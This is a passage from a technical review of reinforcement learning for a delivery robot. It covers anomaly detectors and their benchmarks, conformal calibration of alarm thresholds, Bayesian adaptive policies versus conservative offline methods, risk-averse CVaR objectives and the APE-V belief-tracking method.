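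Counting the demonstrations of each task gave a correlation of 0.82. At the start of the experiment, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, and the policy nearly always failed them. A score can therefore do well on the benchmark mostly by recognising which tasks the training covered. This ability is useful because nobody can look up a demonstration count for a new street. The benchmark is a much weaker guide to how well a score predicts which attempts at a familiar task will fail. On that prediction, two kernel scores reached AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61, and velocity-field disagreement reached 0.55. That test was also weak, since the starting situations within a task hardly differed and 44 per cent of the variation in outcomes came from repeated runs of the same situation.

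Keller and colleagues then deliberately dimmed lights, moved cameras and reworded instructions. The kernel scores distinguished altered starting observations from normal ones with average AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86, compared with 0.80 for velocity-field disagreement. Separate scores for the cameras, the instruction and the position readings could also show which input had changed. The position score detected a 3 cm error in the reported position of the robot's hand with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.62 for velocity-field disagreement. The separate scores did not detect an instruction that named objects absent from the scene, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar, but the scores for the whole policy did.

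A high score doesn't mean that the policy will fail. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without reducing the success rate. One kernel score detected several changes almost perfectly, but some of them lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered the success rate by about 40 points.

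### Changes that no single state reveals

A score that looks at one state at a time cannot detect a fault that appears only in the transition between states. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s when its policy commands braking. Its speed should fall to 0.8 m/s, but faulty brakes slow it only to 0.9 m/s, which is still an ordinary speed two metres from a kerb. A delayed camera is even harder to detect, because every image is a real street scene that arrives late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on the moon lander, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on delayed observations.

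A learned dynamics model can supply the missing expectation. Haider and colleagues built a detector called PEDM from five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. At every step it draws 200 samples from each network and takes the error of the closest one:

$$u_t = \min_{m,k}\left\|s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\right\|^2.$$

PEDM scores a step by the smallest error among a thousand guesses at the next state, so an outcome within the expected randomness scores low if even one guess is close. Mittag and colleagues timed PEDM at about 222 microseconds per step, compared with 0.6 microseconds for computing the error of a single plain model. PEDM also needs to observe the next state, so it can detect a failed stop after it happens but cannot predict the first one.

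The 2023 experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, running, and two with robot arms. The team recorded 50 normal episodes per task. In each test episode, they altered the simulation at a random moment, for instance by changing the robot's mass or the strength of its actions, or by adding a constant push on its body. For severe changes, PEDM reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.96, matching or beating every baseline. For changes of about one per cent, it performed near chance, but most of these misses were harmless because such small changes hardly affected the policy's reward.

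Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such tests leave out faults with a pattern in time. A smudge on a lens produces the same error in image after image. They trained policies with random noise already present, and then, in the middle of an episode, changed how the noise $n_t$ at one step depended on earlier noise, for example to

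$$n_t = \phi\, n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

while keeping its overall size the same. With $\phi$ near 1, an error to the left usually follows another error to the left, though each reading looks as noisy as before. A one-step model already tolerates errors of that size. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics.

Their own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten states, computes hundreds of statistics for each state variable, such as peaks and correlations over time, and looks for unusual combinations. It averaged 0.83 and 0.70 on the same two tests. A second version adds up the evidence with a rule called CUSUM,

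$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + u_t - \bar u\right),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average score in normal conditions, and raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold. If scores normally wander between 0.5 and 1.5 around an average of 1, and a fault lifts the average to 1.2, no single score stands out. The sum grows by about 0.2 per step, though, and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly 25 steps.

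Waiting for evidence is a drawback when the change is abrupt. With severe noise on the actions of the pole-balancing task, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, and its CUSUM version raised the alarm after 1.7 steps on average. The corresponding figures for DEXTER were 0.55 and 69 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together.

Most of DEXTER's statistics turned out to be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) kept only two features per window, the mean and a measure of how closely the latest reading resembles the others. On the tasks the two studies share, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for patterned sensor noise and from 0.70 to 0.79 for patterned noise in the dynamics. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, although DEEDEE needs an extra set of 100 episodes for tuning. DEEDEE was still worse than PEDM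 at detecting abrupt changes. For four of five severe disturbances to one robot arm, PEDM scored 0.95 or more and DEEDEE scored 0.72 or less.

Prashant and colleagues designed a single detector to catch both rare states and changed dynamics. It trains five autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it using the previous state as a label. Their reconstructions are poor for transitions that were rare in training, and the detector flags a transition only if all five errors are high. Each of the four tasks had 2,000 test episodes: 1,000 unchanged, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physical parameters. On the changed environments, the detector's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER, although DEXTER did better on disturbed actions in three of the four tasks. On rare states, the detector's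 AUROC was 0.77 to 0.94.

### When every model agrees and is wrong

Black ice looks like wet asphalt. If the robot brakes on it, the four models from the earlier example may again predict 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 m/s, with the same tiny variance as on dry concrete, while the real speed stays at 0.98 m/s. The models agree because the state and action are both familiar and only the outcome is new, so adding more models trained on the same logs would not help. The prediction error rises after one step, whereas disagreement rises only if the skid carries the robot into an unfamiliar state, which may be too late.

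Models can also agree about unfamiliar inputs, because they share a design and most of their data and may extrapolate in the same direction. Haider and colleagues suspected this when they replaced PEDM's prediction error with the variance of its samples and the AUROC fell from 0.85–0.96 to 0.48–0.74 with the same networks. That variance included the randomness each network predicted as well as the disagreement between networks, so the test doesn't isolate false agreement. When Mittag and colleagues scored disagreement by itself, the gap was smaller, with an average of 0.86 against 0.92 for PEDM.

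Distance scores can fail in a similar way, called feature collapse. If a network maps an unfamiliar image to nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, the distance between them is close to zero, and the score fails to flag the unfamiliar image. Keller and colleagues did nothing during training to prevent this because they wanted a score that engineers could add to any trained policy.

### Comparing detectors on equal terms

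A detector's scores often drift upwards during an episode, even when nothing is wrong. If a test compares steps after a fault with earlier steps from the same episode, this drift can make it look as though the detector has found the fault. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by labelling the later part of fault-free runs as abnormal. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM, separated the two parts. In their earlier moon-lander benchmark, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when each abnormal step was compared with the same step of a matching normal run. The studies of PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE all compared steps within an episode, so drift may have distorted their figures.

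Mittag and colleagues obtained the averages below using matched steps, ten trained policies per task and four kinds of fault. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of abnormal steps. The delays use a different threshold, which about 5 per cent of normal steps exceed.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) | Microseconds per step |
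|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 0.72 | 61% | 47 | 38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 39% | 53 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.86 | 35% | 27 | 2.9 |
| DEXTER | 0.91 | 21% | 46 | 18,400 |
| Prediction error, single model | 0.91 | 24% | 12 | 0.6 |
| PEDM | 0.92 | 22% | 13 | 222 |
| ACTI | 0.96 | 13% | 11 | 1.7 |

ACTI, the new method in that study, compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. The backward model added nothing measurable. The team recommends a version without it, which had a similar AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Much of the gain came from simple processing. At moderate severity, averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 but lengthened the delay from about 2 steps to 6. Adjusting for the normal score at each point in the episode also helped.

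The four faults were sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. The researchers simulated the first three by altering recordings after the run, so the policy never reacted to them. The table therefore provides little evidence about ice or worn brakes, which resemble the harder cases in the moon-lander benchmark. The best detector in that benchmark scored 0.93 when every movement was scaled up but only 0.64 when the change applied to one engine alone.

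### Setting the threshold

The robot needs a rule for when a score is high enough to act on. In the moon-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at its highest score on normal validation data. PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors but the slowest alarm, averaging 272 steps out of a possible 334. In the later comparison, with the lower threshold, its delay was 13 steps. The faults and tasks also differed, but the threshold clearly has a large effect on the delay. A threshold that 5 per cent of normal steps exceed is hardly practical by itself, because a robot that makes ten decisions a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

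Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a tolerated rate of false alarms, $\alpha$. Engineers record $n$ normal runs that were not used in training and note the highest score in each. They sort these maxima from lowest to highest and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th. If the next normal run resembles the others, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. This bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, even if the score is poor at detecting unfamiliar situations.

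This calibration requires the runs to be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Successive steps of one drive are not exchangeable because each resembles the last, which is one reason to use only the maximum score from each run. Runs from different seasons aren't exchangeable either. If engineers calibrate in summer, autumn leaves may raise the score on every harmless drive, and half of those drives might set off the alarm. A shift could also lower the scores and leave the threshold too lax.

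*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates run maxima in much this way for a two-armed robot. It notes that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment because hardware wears, sensors drift and operators change their behaviour. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) relies on experience instead, applying its thresholds to tasks absent from calibration because successful runs had similar scores on old and new tasks. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) warns that thresholds based on older data can give inaccurate estimates of detection rates unless engineers recalibrate them.

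The alarm is, in a sense, meant to detect a loss of exchangeability, so a run that scores above the threshold is evidence that conditions have changed. But harmless changes void the guarantee as readily as dangerous ones. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Normal runs don't show how high the score will go on ice, so they cannot bound the number of dangerous changes that the detector misses. Prashant and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing a rate of correct detections, but they calibrate it on the training environment alone. Such a guarantee would need a further assumption about the errors in changed environments. They also acknowledge that aiming for a high detection rate brings many false alarms.

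When a policy acts on its own score, it can also change the scores it produces later. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that when a group of robots update their safety margins, they behave differently and produce different scores, which can invalidate the guarantee. The same could happen to a delivery robot that slows down whenever its score rises. If engineers calibrated the threshold on drives at full speed, the robot's slower drives are no longer exchangeable with the calibration drives.

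## Why the best policy under uncertainty depends on what has happened so far

A detector can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but the delivery robot still has to act in it. It could keep to actions the logs support, as a conservative method would, or it could try something, watch the result and choose again. Comparing these options requires scoring a policy when its environment is unknown. A natural score is the average return over the environments that remain possible, and the policy that maximises it generally needs memory.

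### A machine with an unseen arm

A two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, is about the smallest example. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. We know from the logs that one arm gives a 1 half the time. Nobody has pulled the other arm, and its probability of giving a 1 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The policy gets 100 pulls.

The machine looks the same before every pull, so a policy that depends only on the current state must choose between the arms with the same probabilities every time. Always pulling the known arm earns 50 on average. Always pulling the unseen arm earns either 10 or 90, which also averages 50. Any random mix of the two arms has the same average.

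Now suppose the policy pulls the unseen arm five times and keeps it only if at least three of them succeed. If the arm is good, the policy keeps it 99 per cent of the time and earns 89.7 on average. If the arm is bad, the policy nearly always drops it and earns 47.7 on average. The overall average is 68.7. A slightly better rule is to drop the unseen arm as soon as it has two more failures than successes.

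| Policy | Earnings if the unseen arm pays 0.1 | Earnings if it pays 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the known arm | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always the unseen arm | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Five trials, then majority | 47.7 | 89.7 | 68.7 |
| Drop the unseen arm at two more failures than successes | 49.0 | 89.5 | 69.3 |

A player who knew the unseen arm's odds would need no memory, because they would pull the better arm every time. Trial pulls make sense only for a player who doesn't know the odds. A robust method, which optimizes only for the worst case, would still choose the known arm here, because its worst-case value is 50, compared with 49.0 for the alternative.

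### Acting in an environment drawn at random

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, made the general argument for policies trained on a limited set of situations, and Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, applied it to offline reinforcement learning. It starts with a prior $P(\mathcal{M})$, which gives each possible MDP a probability before anyone looks at the data. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ turns this into a posterior,

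$$P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{M})\,P(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathcal{M}).$$

If the operators drove on only some of the streets, many MDPs fit the logs equally well. They agree about the logged streets and differ about the rest. The Bayesian offline objective is the expected return over this posterior:

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

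This number is also the expected return in a particular game. At the start of each episode, someone draws an MDP from the posterior and places the agent in it without revealing which one it is. The hidden state of the game is the pair $(s, \mathcal{M})$, and the agent observes only $s$. The pair changes according to

$$P\big((s', \mathcal{M}') \mid (s, \mathcal{M}), a\big) = \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M}]\; P_{\mathcal{M}}(s' \mid s, a),$$

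so the state moves as usual while the MDP stays the same until the episode ends. Because part of the state is hidden, the game is a POMDP, and Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP. Every policy has the same expected return in the game as under the Bayesian objective, so a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history, even though every MDP in the posterior has an optimal policy that needs only the current state.

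Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues stress that the agent never physically enters such a game. The robot always drives in one real city, and the partial observability comes from the uncertainty that remains after training.

The history is informative because the hidden MDP stays fixed: if the brakes are worn at one corner, they are worn at the next.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues showed the effect with a standard collection of clothing images. The agent had to name the item in an image, and after each wrong guess it lost one point and saw the same image again. When an image's label is known, the best policy is to give that label at once, and an agent trained with deep Q-learning learned to do so on the training images. On a new image, it either guessed correctly the first time or repeated its wrong answer at every step. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked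 through the labels by elimination, performed equally well in training but better on new images.

Their invented example of a robot zookeeper shows that uncertainty can also change which strategy is best. The robot can find the otters by peeking through windows, which works 95 per cent of the time, or by reading a map. In the zoos it trained on, it reads the maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than one map in twenty.

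An agent without a memory can need far more steps than one with a memory. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues describe an agent in the middle of a corridor, $n$ steps from either end. The exit is equally likely to be at either end, and each step carries a penalty of 1. An agent with a memory walks to the right-hand end and, if there is no exit, walks to the other. This takes $n$ or $3n$ steps, an average of $2n$. An agent without a memory has to follow the same rule each time it passes a given spot, so if it always goes right from the middle, it can never reach the left-hand end. It therefore has to move partly at random, and Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues proved that this takes at least $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n = 100$, the average is 200 steps with a memory and at least 5,000 without.

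### How much of the history a policy needs

A full history grows with every step, but most of it is irrelevant. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues define the relative belief after a history $h$ as

$$b(h)(\mathcal{M}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{M} \mid h, \mathcal{D})}{P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})},$$

which is how many times more probable each MDP has become since the policy started acting. They proved that some policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s, b)$ maximises the Bayesian objective, so the current state and the relative belief together contain everything useful in the history. After each step, the policy updates the belief by

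$$b'(\mathcal{M}) \propto p_{\mathcal{M}}(r, s' \mid s, a)\; b(\mathcal{M}),$$

which moves weight towards the MDPs that predicted the observed reward and next state.

In the bandit, $b$ starts at 1 for both versions of the unseen arm. After two failures in a row, the probability that the arm is good falls from 50 to 1.2 per cent, so $b$ is about 0.02 for the good version and 1.98 for the bad one. One success followed by three failures gives the same belief, so the policy doesn't need to distinguish between the two histories.

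The best choice still depends on the state, which here includes the number of pulls left. After a single failure, the unknown arm has a 10 per cent chance of being good, and trying it again earns 0.32 less on average than pulling the known arm. Another trial is worth that loss when 90 pulls are left, because a success would make the arm worth considering again, but not when only five are left.

This kind of policy acts differently in the same state only if its belief has changed. If every candidate environment predicts the same outcomes on a street, the robot drives there exactly as a memoryless policy would.

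### Bayes-adaptive MDPs

The idea is older than offline reinforcement learning. Ghosh and colleagues trace it to Bayes-adaptive MDPs, the subject of a dissertation by Duff (2002), *Optimal learning*. A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes the history part of the state, so that nothing relevant remains hidden. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, write its transition probabilities as

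$$T^+\big((s,h), a, (s', has')\big) = \int T(s,a,s')\, P(T \mid h)\, dT,$$

which averages over all transition functions $T$ with their current probabilities as weights. At the start of the bandit example, the unseen arm pays with probability 0.5. After one success that rises to 0.82, and after one failure it falls to 0.18.

A pull therefore both yields a reward and changes the agent's belief. The Bayesian objective values information at exactly the extra reward it makes possible later in the episode, so it needs no separate bonus for exploring.

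The best policy is hard to compute. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe the general problem as intractable and bandits as an exception with relatively efficient solutions. Navigating a city does not fall under that exception. If each of 20 streets may or may not be blocked, there are about a million possible environments, and the robot would have to plan for every way its belief about them might change.

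Earlier Bayesian work mostly used these ideas to help an agent explore during a long period of online learning. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues point out that a deployed policy is instead scored on a single episode. It should explore less than an agent with unlimited time, since it may have little time left to use what it learns.

### An experiment and a theorem

Ni, Derman and colleagues ran a similar bandit experiment. The known arm gave a reward half the time, the logs contained only pulls of that arm, and each test lasted 100 pulls. They fitted an ensemble of reward models to the logs, and the models' predictions differed roughly ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the known one. They then trained agents on the ensemble, with a range of penalties for disagreement among the models.

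With a large penalty, the agent pulled the known arm regardless of the unseen arm's reward. With no penalty, it learned to try the unseen arm briefly and then commit to the better one. The unpenalised agent received slightly less reward than the penalised one when the unseen arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

The same work includes a theorem that relates this advantage to data coverage. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate model $m$ of the environment, define

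$$C(\pi, m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi_m}\left[\mathrm{TV}(m, m^*)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \beta}\left[\mathrm{TV}(m, m^*)^2\right]},$$

where $m^*$ is the true environment and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the predictions of $m$ are from the truth at a given state and action. The numerator averages this error over the situations $\pi$ would reach in $m$, and the denominator over those in the dataset. A high value means that the model is wrong mostly in places the policy goes and the data does not.

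The robust coefficient is the highest value of $C(\pi, m)$ among the candidate models. The Bayesian coefficient averages the numerator and the denominator over the posterior before dividing. Suppose a model with 90 per cent of the posterior weight has a squared error of 0.02 along the policy's route and 0.01 in the data. Another model, with the remaining 10 per cent, has an error of 0.5 along the route and zero in the data. The robust coefficient is infinite because the second model's ratio has a denominator of zero. The Bayesian coefficient is $0.068 / 0.009$, or about 7.6.

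The theorem shows that there are datasets, candidate sets and posteriors for which, with at least some fixed probability, the Bayes-optimal policy beats the robust one by more than

$$\frac{8 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathfrak{M}|/\delta_0)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{robust}}} - \sqrt{C_{\text{Bayes}}}\right).$$

$|\mathfrak{M}|$ is the number of candidates, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the size of the dataset and $\delta_0$ is the fixed probability. $C_{\text{robust}}$ is the robust policy's coefficient. $C_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the larger of two Bayesian coefficients, one for the best policy in the true environment and one for the Bayes-optimal policy. The guaranteed advantage is largest when the dataset is small and doesn't cover the parts of the environment that matter. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show how often real datasets have these properties. It also assumes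 that the true environment has some weight in the posterior.

### What the argument depends on

The posterior is the same as the prior for anything the logs don't cover. The bandit's logs contain no information about the unseen arm, so the even odds were an assumption. If the chance that the arm is good were 1 per cent, five trial pulls followed by the majority rule would earn 48.1 on average, less than the known arm. The break-even chance is about 5.5 per cent, and no amount of data on the known arm could show whether the true chance is above or below that.

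Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues state that the return in the epistemic POMDP equals the expected return at test time if the true MDP is drawn from the prior.

The prior also explains an apparent disagreement between two examples. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues imagine a city where the logs include a few drives along a short side street. An adaptive policy tries the side street and doubles back if it meets something unexpected. Without those drives in the logs, the researchers would expect it to gain nothing over a conservative policy that stays on the main road. Yet Ni, Derman and colleagues trained an agent that gained from trying an arm with no data at all. Their reward models' predictions for that arm happened to fall on both sides of 0.5, so trying it looked worthwhile. In the city, an ensemble trained without data from the side street may contain no model in which the street leads anywhere.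 Ni, Jain and colleagues suggest taking the prior from a large model trained on many kinds of dynamics, which would at least base the prior on experience from other environments.

The posterior must also include a model close to the truth, because updating only redistributes weight among the candidates. In the earlier black ice example, the four models predict that braking will slow the robot to between 0.79 and 0.81 m/s, but it slows only to 0.98. The update shifts weight towards the least wrong model, which predicted 0.81, but all four models still predict that the brakes will work. This problem arises easily when the environment changes, because the candidates come from logs recorded before the change. The Bayesian argument covers worn brakes only if some candidate has worn brakes, and it covers ice that forms halfway through a drive only if some candidate allows for that.

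Mistakes also have to be recoverable. In the examples so far, the agent can walk back down the corridor or return to the known arm, and it loses little by trying. Suppose instead that the bad version of the unseen arm breaks the machine on the first pull. Trying the arm then earns 90 or nothing, an average of 45, and the Bayes-optimal policy does not try it. If the chance of a good arm rises to 60 per cent, the average becomes 54, and the optimal policy pulls the arm despite a 40 per cent chance of breaking the machine. The objective counts irreversible harm only if the posterior includes it, and then only as a loss to weigh against gains.

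How much memory helps depends on the task. Ni, Derman and colleagues tested their Bayesian method, NEUBAY, with and without the history. Removing the history lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on 12 simulated walking and running tasks, and from 43.2 to 1.3 on four maze tasks. On nine other walking and running tasks, with narrower data, the memoryless version scored slightly higher, at 66.8 against 64.7. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues also found only small gains on standard walking and running benchmarks, and suspect that those datasets rarely leave several distinct possibilities to choose between.

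### The case for conservatism

Many researchers think offline reinforcement learning should put conservatism first. Ni, Jain and colleagues argue against this view in a position paper, but they also set out the case for it. The main reason is that Q-functions tend to overvalue actions missing from the logs, so a policy that can still choose those actions is vulnerable to these errors. Keeping to familiar behaviour also helps meet safety requirements where failures would be serious.

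Their reply concerns policies that keep learning from experience after deployment. An action missing from the logs is untried, but not necessarily bad. If offline training makes the policy very unlikely to choose that action, the policy may never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. They add that there are other ways to address overestimation, such as training on longer simulated runs, which rely less on the Q-function. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary.

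An alternative is to leave adaptation to later online training. Ni, Jain and colleagues find this reasonable when interaction is plentiful, but object to it when interaction is scarce, because online training starts from the policy the offline stage produced, and exploring outwards from a narrow policy can be slow.

Pessimism can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues built a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and gave the agent an image whose category indicates the unlocked door. Their conservative baseline scored each action by the ensemble's average value minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the ensemble has two models. One assigns 9 to going right and 1 to going up, the other assigns the reverse, and both assign 4 to standing still. With a penalty equal to the standard deviation, going right and going up each score $5 - 4 = 1$, so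 the agent stands still. In their experiments, the conservative agent did get stuck on some new images before it had tried any door. An adaptive agent can try one door and, if it is locked, go to another.

Experiments on larger tasks support both sides. When Ni, Derman and colleagues added a disagreement penalty to NEUBAY, its score on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8. On the maze tasks, even the smallest penalty they tried cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. They recommend adding penalties back where safety is critical.

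The reply is convincing for a robot that can test a shortcut with little loss and then use it a hundred times. It is weaker for a single decision that could injure someone, because the policy may have no later chance to benefit from what it learned. Conservative methods also have a more developed theory. For example, Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires data on only one good policy. Ni, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that comparable guarantees for policies that discover good unseen actions remain largely an open problem.

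### Risk-averse Bayesian objectives

A designer can choose an objective between average-case and worst-case performance. Rigter and colleagues keep the Bayes-adaptive MDP but maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the return, which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary Bayesian objective, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero the objective approaches the worst case.

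They proved that CVaR equals the expected return against an imagined adversary with a limited budget. The adversary can multiply the prior probability of an environment $m$ by $\delta(m)$, and the probability of each transition within it by a factor $\xi_m$, as long as probabilities still sum to 1 and every possible run satisfies

$$\delta(m)\, \prod_t \xi_m(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

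With $\alpha = 0.25$, the budget is 4, so the adversary could double both the probability that the brakes are worn and the probability of an unlucky skid. The objective therefore guards against epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. Rigter and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a taxi whose direct route is usually fastest but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic coincides with a run of red lights.

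In the bandit, a rule that drops the unseen arm once it has two more failures than successes earns 49.0 if the arm is bad and 89.5 if it is good. If we ignore luck within each run, $\alpha = 0.75$ lets the adversary raise the probability that the arm is bad from one half to two thirds. The rule is then worth 62.5, which is better than the known arm's 50. If the designer sets $\alpha$ below about 0.51, the adversary can make a bad arm nearly certain, and the policy stays with the known arm instead of experimenting.

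A policy trained on this objective still updates its belief, so it can become less cautious about an unknown environment as evidence arrives. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a related objective that applies CVaR to uncertainty about the model. Its value estimate is on average below the true value by an amount that depends on that uncertainty, and it converges to the true value as data accumulates. CQL's penalty, by contrast, does not change after training.

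CVaR can also make a policy less cautious after a setback. In the algorithm that Rigter and colleagues propose, the risk level changes during the run. If the adversary has doubled the probability of a bad outcome and that outcome occurs, a level of 0.25 rises to 0.5, and the policy accepts more risk from then on. This is consistent with optimizing for the worst quarter of whole runs, but an operator might expect a robot to take more care after a skid.

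The calculation is harder than ordinary Bayesian planning because the adversary has a continuous range of choices at every step. Rigter and colleagues approximate it with a tree search that concentrates on promising futures, and their method significantly outperformed the baselines in two test domains.

A risk-averse policy still depends on the prior. If the posterior gives black ice a probability of 0.1 per cent, an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ can raise it to at most 1 per cent. If no candidate environment contains black ice, the probability stays at zero for any $\alpha$.

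## Training policies that track a belief about their environment

An optimal adaptive policy needs only the current state and a belief about which environment it is in, but nobody can compute such a policy exactly for a task as large as driving through a city. Two methods use neural networks to learn an approximation. APE-V, which Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues proposed in 2022 together with their theory, gives the policy an explicit belief as an input. NEUBAY, which Ni, Derman and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses a network with memory to summarise what has happened instead of an explicit belief.

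### APE-V's belief over value functions

The exact belief update requires the probability of the latest reward and next state under each candidate environment. For a robot with cameras, each candidate would have to predict the next image. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues thought that a fixed dataset would rarely be enough to learn an accurate posterior over environment models, so they used a posterior over Q-functions instead. A Q-function gives one number per action, which reflects the rewards and transitions of its environment.

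APE-V trains an ensemble of $n$ Q-functions, $\hat Q_1, \dots, \hat Q_n$, each standing for one candidate environment. The belief $b$ is a list of $n$ weights that add up to 1, and every episode starts with all of them at $1/n$.

A Q-function doesn't predict the next state, but experience can still contradict it. If it is correct, the value of an action equals, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. After each step, APE-V measures how far each member of the ensemble is from satisfying this,

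$$\delta_k = \hat Q_k(s,b,a) - \left(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\hat Q_k(s',b,a')\right]\right),$$

and lowers the weights of the members with large errors:

$$b'_k = \frac{b_k\, e^{-\delta_k^2}}{\sum_j b_j\, e^{-\delta_j^2}}.$$

Suppose three members start with equal weights and their squared errors after one step are 0.1, 1 and 4. The exponentials of the negative errors are 0.905, 0.368 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 1.291, gives new weights of 0.701, 0.285 and 0.014. If the next step produces the same errors, the weights become 0.858, 0.142 and less than 0.001.

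For the delivery robot, one member might value turning into a side street at 8 because it treats the street as a short cut, while another values the turn at 3. The robot turns in and sees a fence across the road. Both members value this position at about 2, so the first member's estimate has fallen by about 6 and the second's by only about 1. Nearly all the weight moves to the second member, so the robot will be less likely to turn into the next side street if the second member also values that turn less than the first does.

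The squared error is only a stand-in for a probability. In the earlier bandit, one failure should lower the chance that the unseen arm is good from 50 to 10 per cent, but if two members value a single pull of that arm at 0.9 and 0.1, APE-V's rule lowers it only to 31 per cent. The result also depends on the units of reward. If all rewards and values were doubled, the best of the three members above would have a weight of 0.97 after one step instead of 0.70, although the evidence is the same.

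### Training on beliefs the logs do not contain

The logs record states, actions and rewards, but no beliefs, so APE-V makes beliefs up. For each logged transition it draws a random belief $b$, works out the belief $b'$ that the update rule would produce, and adjusts every Q-function to reduce

$$\left(\hat Q_k(s,b,a) - \left(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s',b')}\left[\hat Q_k(s',b',a')\right]\right)\right)^2.$$

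The value at the next step depends on the updated belief $b'$, so an action's value includes the benefit of using what the agent learns from it. Trying a door handle may earn no reward by itself, but it has value if the agent will choose better actions once it knows that the door is locked.

The policy learns to maximise the weighted average of the members' values, $\sum_k b_k \hat Q_k(s,b,a)$, for all the beliefs it might later hold. Suppose one member values going left at 10 and going right at 2, and another values left at 0 and right at 7. With equal weights, left is worth 5 and right 4.5, so the policy goes left. If the evidence shifts the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, left is worth 3 and right 5.5, so the policy goes right without any change to its learned parameters.

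Most ensemble methods for offline learning use a rule fixed in training to combine their members, such as always taking the lowest value. APE-V instead trains a policy for every possible weighting of the members and picks the weighting during the episode. The robot therefore needs the Q-functions while it acts, unlike MOPO's ensemble, which is used only in training.

### Locked doors and unseen mazes

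Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues tested APE-V in the room with four doors, where the agent has 50 steps to get out. An image of an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck indicates which door is unlocked. The ensemble had five members and was trained on a limited set of images, so its estimates for some new images were uncertain.

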